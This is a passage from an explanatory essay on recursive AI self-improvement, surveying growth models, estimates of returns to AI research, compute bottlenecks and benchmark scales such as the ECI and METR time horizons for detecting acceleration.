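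This is close to Goertzel's plan for raising artificial toddlers. In a profile by Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, Steunebrink compares the process to childhood, and Kumar explains that it gives researchers time to correct the system while the stakes are low. It has the same weakness as Goertzel's plan, because a test on a young system may not show what an older one would do.

Tests can miss rare faults even in a system that isn't deceptive. If a change causes a serious failure in one task out of 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that a thousand random tasks won't reveal it. Repeated testing can also let useless changes through. If a test passes a useless change 5% of the time, a developer who tries fifty useless changes will accept two or three of them on average.

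*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes SEA, a system with a fixed limit on the risk of wrongly accepting changes. Each change has to pass a statistical test that counts against this limit. "Anytime-valid" means that the statistics hold even if someone checks the results repeatedly and stops at any point. But SEA gets this guarantee by freezing the underlying model and changing only a small add-on and the software around it. The tests can only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces, which rules out much of what people fear or hope for from recursive self-improvement.

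Most working systems give up formal guarantees altogether. The Darwin Gödel Machine, despite its name, judges its rewrites by benchmark scores.

### The introspection threshold

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, July 2026) proposes a condition that self-improving systems might have to meet. It starts from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below some critical level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it could build equally or more complex ones. His design for a self-copying machine had two parts, a working body and a blueprint of that body.

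Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to software, using a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. Kleene showed that for any computable procedure *f* that turns every program into another program, some program *e* behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. If *f* turns each program into one that simulates the original for a limited number of steps, then *e* simulates itself, which Zhang and colleagues call "introspection". They add steps that evaluate the simulation and modify the code, producing a program that examines and improves itself.

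They offer proofs of four results. Programs of this type can eventually turn themselves into any other program, including worse ones. Any self-contained program with this complete power to modify itself must have both a body and a description of the body. No general procedure can determine, for every program and every change, whether the change is an improvement. Their program is equivalent to a Gödel machine when given suitable evaluation and modification steps, so Schmidhuber's optimality theorem also applies to it in that case.

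The threshold is a conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it starts out with this ability to introspect. The proof about bodies and descriptions concerns the power to make any possible change, and a system might improve for a long time without that power. Zhang and colleagues also judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", partly because they lack full access to their own workings. They present this as an assessment of how the models are built, and it doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

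Even if both the conjecture and the assessment are right, we may not learn much from them about AI companies. A language model can't read all its own weights while it answers a question, but the company that trained it has the weights and the training code. The conjecture concerns improvement without human intervention, so it doesn't limit improvement when people and models build the next model together.

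### No rates of growth

All of these results are conditional, and none of them includes a rate of growth. Schmidhuber's theorem would hold for a Gödel machine that found one rewrite saving 1% of its running time and never found another, and also for one that repeatedly doubled its speed. The theorem concerns whether each rewrite is worth making, not how large the gains are or how soon the next one comes. Predicting the pace of self-improvement requires a model of how research effort turns into progress, with measured parameters.

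## The growth model that shows which quantities matter

Most of the recent models of self-improving AI adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In his model, ideas get harder to find as technology advances. That would explain why economic growth stayed roughly steady during the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. But if the researchers are software, better software also means more researchers, and the pace of progress depends on which effect is stronger.

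A toy example from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the nonprofit research group Forethought, shows both effects. Suppose a fixed stock of chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of its software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down. The break-even point is four papers, because progress keeps the same pace when each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the last.

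### The growth equation

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that software gets out of a given amount of computing power. In Jones's model, S grows at the rate

g = θ · L^λ · S^(−β)

where L is research labour and θ covers everything else that affects the pace. The exponent λ measures how well extra researchers combine. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, since some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about a quarter if the number of researchers stays the same.

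While people do the research, L depends on hiring. If AI does all of it on fixed hardware, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers the hardware can run, so L is proportional to S. Substituting S for L gives

g ∝ S^λ · S^(−β) = S^(λ−β)

Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are greater than 1.

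The same ratio describes research by people. Growth stays steady only if L^λ rises as fast as S^β, which happens when efficiency grows r times as fast as research labour. In the long run, each doubling of cumulative research then produces r doublings of efficiency. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the history of human research, before AI can do all the research itself. But the estimate will apply once AI does the research only if AI researchers work in parallel about as well as human ones and ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate.

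### A worked example

Suppose AI does all the research, λ is 0.6, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. The table gives the results in months for two values of β.

| Doubling | β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| Third | 4.5 | 7.4 |
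| Fourth | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| First ten together | 35 | 100 |

With r at 0.8, progress never stops, but each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last. With r at 1.5, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would take a total of 6 / (1 − 2^(−0.2)), or about 46 months.

The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up, but not by how much. Forethought's illustrations leave out duplicated work, which sets λ to 1. If r is still 1.5, each doubling then takes 79% as long as the one before, instead of 87%, and the infinite series of doublings takes 29 months instead of 46. Forecasting dates therefore requires separate values for λ and β, as well as the length of the first doubling.

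A low r also doesn't guarantee slow progress. Forethought expects full automation to bring a large one-off increase in research labour, perhaps enough to cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two. In its example with r at 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, yet the software becomes about thirty times as efficient in less than a year.

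### Why the series can't run to infinity

In the example where r is 1.5, software would be about a million times as efficient after 43 months, and its efficiency would then double infinitely many times in the next three months. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects this. Some factor the equation leaves out must limit growth before then.

The improvements may run out. A constant β implies that enough research will always produce another doubling, but fixed hardware presumably has some best possible software. Forethought expects r to fall towards zero as AI approaches that limit. It sees no reason for the limit to lie just above the level of the first fully automated researchers, partly because people seem to learn with far less computation than it would take to train such a system. Ord points out that progress might stop well short of any ultimate limit if neural networks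 are a poor design or the training data lack information about some skills.

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas a real AI system has to finish, test and start using an improvement before it benefits. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the "generation time". He proves that growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if infinitely many cycles fit in before that date, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If every cycle takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and growth over that year is finite however large each gain is.

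Training a new model can take months, which limits how short the generation time can be for improvements that require it. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training became thirty times as efficient, they could cut a two-month run to twenty days and still put ten times as much effective computing power into the model. Ord agrees that this would help for a while, but expects the training time to reach a minimum.

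He suggests it is more plausible that growth speeds up while AI is shortening the loop, settles into a fast exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and eventually levels off. Growth can also keep accelerating without becoming infinite. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the next and so on, it would eventually outpace every exponential but still be finite on any given date. So an r above 1 is better understood as a condition for progress to speed up over some range than as a prediction of infinite growth.

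### Partial automation and computing power

The example assumes that research needs nothing except labour. AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and today they still need people. To include such a bottleneck, economists replace L in the growth equation with research effort R, which combines AI labour with another input E:

R = [a · L^ρ + (1 − a) · E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

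Here a is the weight on labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour became 1% cheaper relative to computing power, a laboratory minimising its costs would raise its ratio of labour to computing power by σ%.

Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weight, and AI labour then grows a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed. If σ is 2, research effort grows about thirtyfold. If σ is 1, where the formula becomes the square root of L times E, it grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no amount of extra labour would make it more than double.

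This can reverse the result of the worked example. With σ at 1 and equal weights, research effort grows only as the square root of S, so r falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and progress slows. With σ below 1, the feedback weakens as labour becomes more plentiful, so progress that accelerates at first may stop accelerating. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their results were inconclusive, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote.

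Much depends on whether E stays fixed when the number of chips does. Forethought argues that more efficient software makes experiments use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. If the number of useful experiments grew in step with S, a shortage of experiments would not hold back research. This works best if small experiments reveal how large models will behave, as they sometimes do. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But if useful experiments have to be as large as the latest models, and those models keep growing, the bottleneck remains.

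For partial automation, E is the human work that AI can't yet replace. Amdahl's law is the extreme case where σ is zero. Under that law, going from 80% to 90% automation raises the maximum speed-up from five times to ten. This step could therefore double research effort and, with λ at 0.6, raise the growth rate by about half, even if r were well below 1. So an acceleration while AI is taking over more tasks is weak evidence about what will happen once it has taken over all of them.

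### Cunningham's separate links

Cunningham and eight other economists don't assume that doubling software efficiency doubles research labour. They break the feedback into links that researchers could, in principle, measure separately. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Because the links form a chain, their elasticities multiply. On fixed hardware, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

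- the return to research, which is λ/β in the simple model and so equals r
- how much research effort rises when AI models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when algorithms become more efficient

The simple model is the special case where the last two quantities multiply to 1. A low value for one quantity can offset a high value for another. For example, if r is 1.5 but a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency eventually raises research effort by only 0.5%, the product is 0.75 and the feedback alone can't sustain an acceleration.

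Cunningham and colleagues consider the response of research effort to capability the hardest of the three to measure. It is part of the link that the two METR researchers who co-wrote the paper were least sure about. Nobody has a good scientific account of what makes a model useful for research, or of how a higher benchmark score changes what a laboratory gets done. But the economists need to know only how much research effort rises with each further gain in capability, and end-to-end studies of research might show this directly.

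They do offer a rough calculation, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure capability. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return to research equal to 1. From the past relationship between computing power and ECI scores, they infer that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional ECI point raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model when it launched its coding agent in early 2025. If AI has raised the output of Anthropic's staff fourfold, as they reported, and gave them no uplift in early 2025, the gain is about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have raised their output more than ninefold.

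So the feedback appears too weak so far, but the calculation could easily be wrong. The fourfold figure came from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points belong to a different model. Staff probably overestimated their uplift, and an uplift in human work overstates the gain in total research effort, which also depends on computing power. Both errors would make the true figure lower than 9%. But an average over the whole period could hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing. The threshold also depends on the assumed return to research. If that return were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to just under 8%, and 9% would be enough. METR's researchers call the calculation "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

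### Growth spurts and narrow gains

The links can also change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues imagine that training a model involves two necessary processes whose computing costs add together, and that AI can improve only one of them. Overall efficiency A then depends on the efficiency of each process:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the two processes start out using equal resources, making A₂ infinitely efficient halves the total resources needed and so only doubles A. Progress would surge while AI was improving A₂, then stall unless AI learned to improve A₁ as well. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work where answers are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network.

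AI could also become much better at research on algorithms without improving as much at other work, because the feedback loop depends only on the abilities that produce better algorithms. A laboratory might therefore see accelerating gains in algorithmic efficiency and on coding and mathematics benchmarks while progress on messier tasks stayed slow. Measuring one kind of ability would not show how the other was changing.

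Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they are useful. Past algorithmic progress has helped large models more than small ones. In one extreme version of the growth model, improving the algorithms eventually does nothing unless training runs also get larger. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for different ones. We can't tell from the historical pattern alone which explanation is right.

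Hardware is unlikely to stay fixed, because more capable models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce still more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop in a larger version of their growth model. It makes acceleration easier to sustain but probably works more slowly than the software loop, and they would need five more elasticities to calculate its strength.

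### Burtsev's reproduction number

The same threshold appears in a different form in work by the AI researcher Mikhail Burtsev. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a "reproduction number" for improvements, much like the *k* of Fermi's reactor:

reproduction number = (recursive gain × share transmitted) / frontier hardening

Recursive gain is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. The share transmitted is the part of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system. Frontier hardening is how quickly further progress gets harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the combined value of these three quantities is above 1, and fade if it is below 1.

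If we measure progress by the logarithm of software efficiency, and the whole gain reaches the next system, the simple model's reproduction number is λ/β, which is the same as r. Ord uses r differently, for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is 1.2 in the accelerating example and 0.85 in the slowing one. His r and the report's λ/β both exceed 1 when λ exceeds β. All these models make similar assumptions about research, so their agreement on the threshold doesn't independently confirm that real research works this way.

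Burtsev's version makes it easier to separate fast progress from self-amplifying progress. In his basic model, doubling the staff and budget speeds everything up without changing the reproduction number. A company could therefore advance quickly with a number below 1, or pass 1 while its progress still looked ordinary. Feedback can matter a great deal even if the number never reaches 1. In one such scenario, it brings artificial superintelligence forward by about 22 years, from 96 years after the start to 74. These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate different cases and no direct estimates of it exist.

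His model also includes a delay before each improvement helps with further research. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month delay, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most 50% every six months, however much money and labour the company adds. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the delay or raise the reproduction number.

Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and improvements at the other company add 0.4. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. A measurement inside one company could therefore fall below the threshold while the industry as a whole is above it.

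### Close to the threshold

Small differences matter most when r is close to 1. If λ stays at 0.6 and the first doubling still takes six months, the next two doublings take 5.8 and 5.6 months when β is 0.55, so progress accelerates, but 6.2 and 6.4 months when β is 0.65, so progress slows. After a year and a half, the doubling times would differ by only a few weeks, which is well within the error of most measurements of AI progress.

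Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth equation, even an exact measurement over a limited range cannot prove or rule out an explosion. Returns could be high now and collapse later, or start low and rise. He still counts an observed elasticity above 1 as evidence for an explosion, but thinks researchers should also track how the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time could fall.

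The equation gives the threshold, but λ, β and σ have to come from data. Most of the available data come from a period when people did the research and computing power was growing rapidly, whereas the simplest version of the model describes AI doing the research with a fixed amount of computing power.

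## Estimates of those quantities from past research

Economists estimate r by finding the values of λ and β that best fit data on a field's research input and efficiency gains over time. When growth is steady, they can instead divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies this simpler method to the whole US economy. Between 1948 and 2014, research input grew by 5.15% a year, while productivity (the output the economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) grew by 1.41%. The ratio is 0.27, so each doubling of research raised productivity by about a fifth.

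### What a steady trend leaves open

Erdil and colleagues also fitted the full growth equation to the same data. They got an r of about 0.25, close to the shortcut's estimate, but their separate estimates of λ and β were imprecise. They estimated λ at 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, and β at 5.42, with a standard error of 2.51.

Research and productivity rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, which makes λ and β hard to estimate separately. If both series grow steadily, a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.4 fits them exactly as well as a λ of 0.9 with a β of 0.6, because r is 1.5 in both cases. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data constrain the separate values about as well as three years of uncorrelated data would. A long, smooth history is therefore some evidence about whether AI progress would accelerate, but very weak evidence about how sharply.

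They also couldn't rule out that λ is zero. When they refitted the equation to 100 simulated versions of the data, six gave a negative λ, which would mean extra research slows progress. They conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of research affects productivity at all.

### Estimates for software

The US economy is a poor guide to AI software, so Erdil and colleagues also studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Newer versions need less computing power to play as well as older ones, which gives a direct measure of efficiency. Doubling the program's computing power raises its rating by about 100 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. They estimated r for chess at 0.83, just below the threshold for acceleration.

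Estimates for machine learning have mostly been higher. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for language models and for computer vision, where programs learn to recognise images. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden also estimated it for computer vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collected these figures and added a new one.

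| Field | Source | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Erdil and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.14–0.36 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several software fields | Forethought | none given | 1–4 |
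| Mainly language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the ranges for software include values above and below 1. The result also depends heavily on what counts as research input. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. If computing power for experiments also counts as research input, total input grew about 3.2-fold a year, and r falls to 0.8. If the input is research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which grew by only about 23% a year, r rises to 4.4.

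Companies use ideas that other people publish, which favours counting the whole sector. But most of the sector may contribute little to the leading models, which favours a narrower measure. Erdil and colleagues point out that narrow measures often grow much faster in a young field simply because they start from a lower base. They had hoped to use the data to choose the best measure, but often none predicted progress much better than the assumption that research input made no difference.

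### Whether labour can replace computing power

Whether a high r would sustain an acceleration on fixed hardware also depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, and 11 of them are for DeepMind.

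They assumed that each company buys the cheapest combination of staff and computing power that will do its research. Under that assumption,

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where K is computing power for research, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of computation. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computation. If companies respond by giving each employee 2.6% more computing power, σ is 2.6. If they hardly change the ratio, σ is close to zero.

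Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation in two ways. When they measured K as the raw amount of computation, σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), implying that labour could replace computing power fairly easily. When they instead measured K as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

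The two results conflict because computation became much cheaper relative to wages while full-size experiments became more expensive. As the price of computation fell, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as one would expect if they could easily switch to it from labour. But the amount of computation needed for the largest models grew faster than its price fell. If the price of computation halves while the largest model needs ten times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Measured by the price of a full-size experiment, companies were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive relative to wages, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace it with labour.

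It is hard to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first, but if its specification were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed σ, and it changed σ from 2.58 to −0.10. The result for full-size experiments also has a weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. Their number of full-size experiments is therefore constant throughout the data, even though they wanted to learn how companies trade experiments against staff.

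The result for raw computation is also less certain than it looks. Whitfill and Wu say that their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but σ fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computation differently, and a value below 1 would make computing power a bottleneck. With data from 2020 onwards, σ was 1.49, but the standard error was 0.67.

Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, growth on fixed hardware could explode only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, which they consider implausible. AI systems doing research might avoid this limit by learning more from small experiments than people do. The model includes a factor for how well researchers extrapolate from small experiments to large ones. A constant factor doesn't change the conclusion, but one that kept rising would ease the hardware shortage. We can't tell from the company data whether AI would raise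 this factor, because people did nearly all the extrapolating in the years the data cover.

### More tasks and cheaper work

The simple growth model treats a more efficient AI as a larger number of researchers. Tadepalli objects that this lets quantity substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

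His own model has two requirements. AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, which he calls capability, and it has to produce more research per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do, which he calls efficiency. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. Progress accelerates on its own only if the returns to research are above 1 for both capability and efficiency, measured separately.

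Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks on which to measure capability, so Tadepalli estimates its growth indirectly:

1. He takes METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
2. Software accounts for about 46% of this growth and computing power for the rest. On fixed hardware, a doubling would therefore take about 285 days.
3. To see how work is spread across short and long tasks, he uses 96 tasks that METR had timed skilled people doing. From these he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people.
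4. He then calculates how much this raises the limit that human work places on research.

The last step depends heavily on σ, which here measures how well progress on one research task can substitute for progress on another. If people still have to do a fifth of the tasks, research can go at most five times as fast when σ is zero, as in Amdahl's law, and at most about 62 times as fast when σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. He took that value from a model of automation across the whole economy because no estimate exists for AI research.

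The return for capability is estimated at 3.45, well above the threshold, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, and the return for efficiency at 1.07. Tadepalli then drew random values for all the inputs from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence.

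Only 15 of the 96 timed tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. The capability estimate therefore extrapolates from short tasks to research projects that last months, but it has some room for error. If Tadepalli fits the pattern to tasks longer than one hour, the return falls to about 1.4. If software also accounts for only 31% of the growth in time horizons, the low end of his range, instead of 46%, the return drops just below 1.

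The efficiency estimate has no such margin, and its sources disagree widely. Tadepalli averages four of them, giving half the weight to a study of how much less computation a model needs to reach a fixed score on science questions. That study found a 3.2-fold improvement a year, which alone would give an r of 1.36. Two studies of training found improvements of about 2.7-fold and 2.5-fold. A fourth study found that most past gains came from methods that help much more as models get larger. Without those gains, efficiency improved by only about 9% a year, which gives an r of 0.1. This lowest figure might be the most relevant if hardware is fixed.

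Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments. It concerns whether AI can replace human thinking in research, so even a return well above 1 would not resolve Whitfill and Wu's worry about full-size experiments.

### Naam's estimate

The technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam was more sceptical in a September 2026 guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog. He calculated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is the threshold.

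Any figure of this kind depends on how much more research gets done as AI becomes more capable, and on how much progress the extra research brings. In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assumed a return to research of 1 and a fourfold rise in research effort. Self-sustaining acceleration would have needed more than a ninefold rise, so on those assumptions the loop would have to be only about 1.6 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam's figure would require either a rise in research effort of only 25% to 55%, with the same return, or a return between about 0.16 and 0.32, with the fourfold rise. Returns in that range are close to the estimate for the whole US economy but far below those for software in the table.

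Naam relies on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks to estimate the effect of AI on research. Without human help, the models succeeded at only 86% of tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate fell to 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes, while Claude Mythos Preview's fell to 80% at about three hours on METR's tests. Naam accepts that the tasks differ but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain. The gap looks smaller at lower success rates, since OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

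A model that needs occasional help can still save a researcher a lot of time, so these records are better evidence against full automation than against a strong loop. They could also cast doubt on Tadepalli's estimate, which uses the growth of the time horizon rather than its length. The estimate would still hold if real research were simply harder than METR's tests. However, Naam reports that OpenAI's results for July were similar to the average for January to July, and if the horizon for real research is hardly growing, the capability return could be far below 3.45. But seven months is a short period, and researchers may hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

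Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, notes that Naam also argues that research has diminishing returns. Smith describes a similar finding by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Diminishing returns make an intelligence explosion less likely but don't rule it out, since even the growth model's examples of accelerating growth assume that ideas get harder to find.

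Evidence from November 2026 points to a stronger loop than Naam's figure implies. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In that case, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, and research effort must have risen by at least 80%. If this happened over a gain in capability similar to the one Cunningham and colleagues considered, the loop would need to be at most about four times stronger. But the 80% attributed to AI is a guess, and *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports critics' objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power grew even faster than its models' capabilities. A single doubling of the pace also doesn't show that the next gain in capability will bring another.

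### From human researchers to AI researchers

All these estimates describe research by people, and AI systems doing research may interfere with one another's work more or less than people do. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects them to interfere more. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that AI will become central to building new models, but that friction will grow as the work gets more complex, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

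Part of Lambert's argument is that thousands of copies of a model tend to come up with similar ideas and are hard for people to direct. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents working in parallel, but few could think of 300 useful tasks for them every day, and he expects AI managers to have the same problem. Both problems would lower λ in the growth model. If λ were 0.6 for people but 0.3 for AI, and β stayed at 0.4, r would fall from 1.5 to 0.75. A forecast based on historical data would then wrongly predict an acceleration.

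Lambert also thinks the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a fixed test, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without harming what the model already does well. When he was a doctoral student, researchers had high hopes for "AutoML", software that automatically searches for better network designs, but it never changed his job. He adds that people will keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power, though he considers this a smaller source of friction.

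He gives no measurements of how fast friction grows. Human researchers also duplicate work and struggle with complicated systems, so the historical values of λ and β already include some of this friction. His argument lowers the forecast only if friction is worse for AI or increases as systems become more complex.

The error could also go the other way. The historical series show what happened when companies hired more people of roughly the same ability. In none of them did researchers become much more capable, so the series can't show whether a better researcher might find in a month something that weaker researchers would never find, however many there were.

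## Looking for acceleration in test scores

Estimates from past research describe what people achieved, so they can't show whether AI has already begun to speed up research. If it has, new models should bring larger improvements than earlier ones did, or arrive closer together. We can look for this in test scores if we first put them on a scale where steady progress makes a straight line and acceleration bends it upward.

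### How the scales are built

Epoch's ECI relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply it to AI by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

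Ho and colleagues then search for the values of C, D and a that best match 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They can compare two models even if no test was given to both. If one model scores 80% on an easy test and another scores 20% on a hard one, the scores of other models that were given both tests show how much harder the second test is.

The equation doesn't fix the scale's zero point or unit size. Doubling every C and D while halving every a, for example, leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, explains that Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This doesn't meaningfully make GPT-5 15% more capable. But these choices can't create a bend in the line, because they only stretch or shift all of it.

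Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 a year in the study's original units (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), or roughly 13 ECI points a year (11 to 16). They acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. Claude models, for example, did better than the equation predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Two models with the same index could therefore differ a lot in how useful they are for AI research.

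METR's time horizon uses human working time as its scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculates it from 228 software tasks. About four people typically attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it couldn't get a valid time this way, so it used an expert's figure instead. Each model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits the equation

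ln(p / (1 − p)) = u − v · log₂(t)

where p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The value of u depends on the model's ability, and v measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero.

A model's success rate can fall very slowly as tasks get longer. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours for 50% success and one hour for 80%. On those figures, v is about 0.36, and the model would still complete about 41% of 28-hour tasks. If its measured success on those tasks were only nine percentage points higher, its 50% horizon would double.

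Nguyen and Fithian also tested whether a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. A curve predicted held-out results better than a straight line did. Using the curve, they found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

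This could make a steady improvement in ability look like an acceleration, because horizons would grow unusually fast while models passed through that range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially overall.

### Epoch's comparison of curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for acceleration in four data series: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch fitted eight curves to each series, where y is the score and t is the number of years since the first result.

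| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | The pace stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models follow their own line |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with at most one change of slope | The pace may change once |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
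| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | The pace rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

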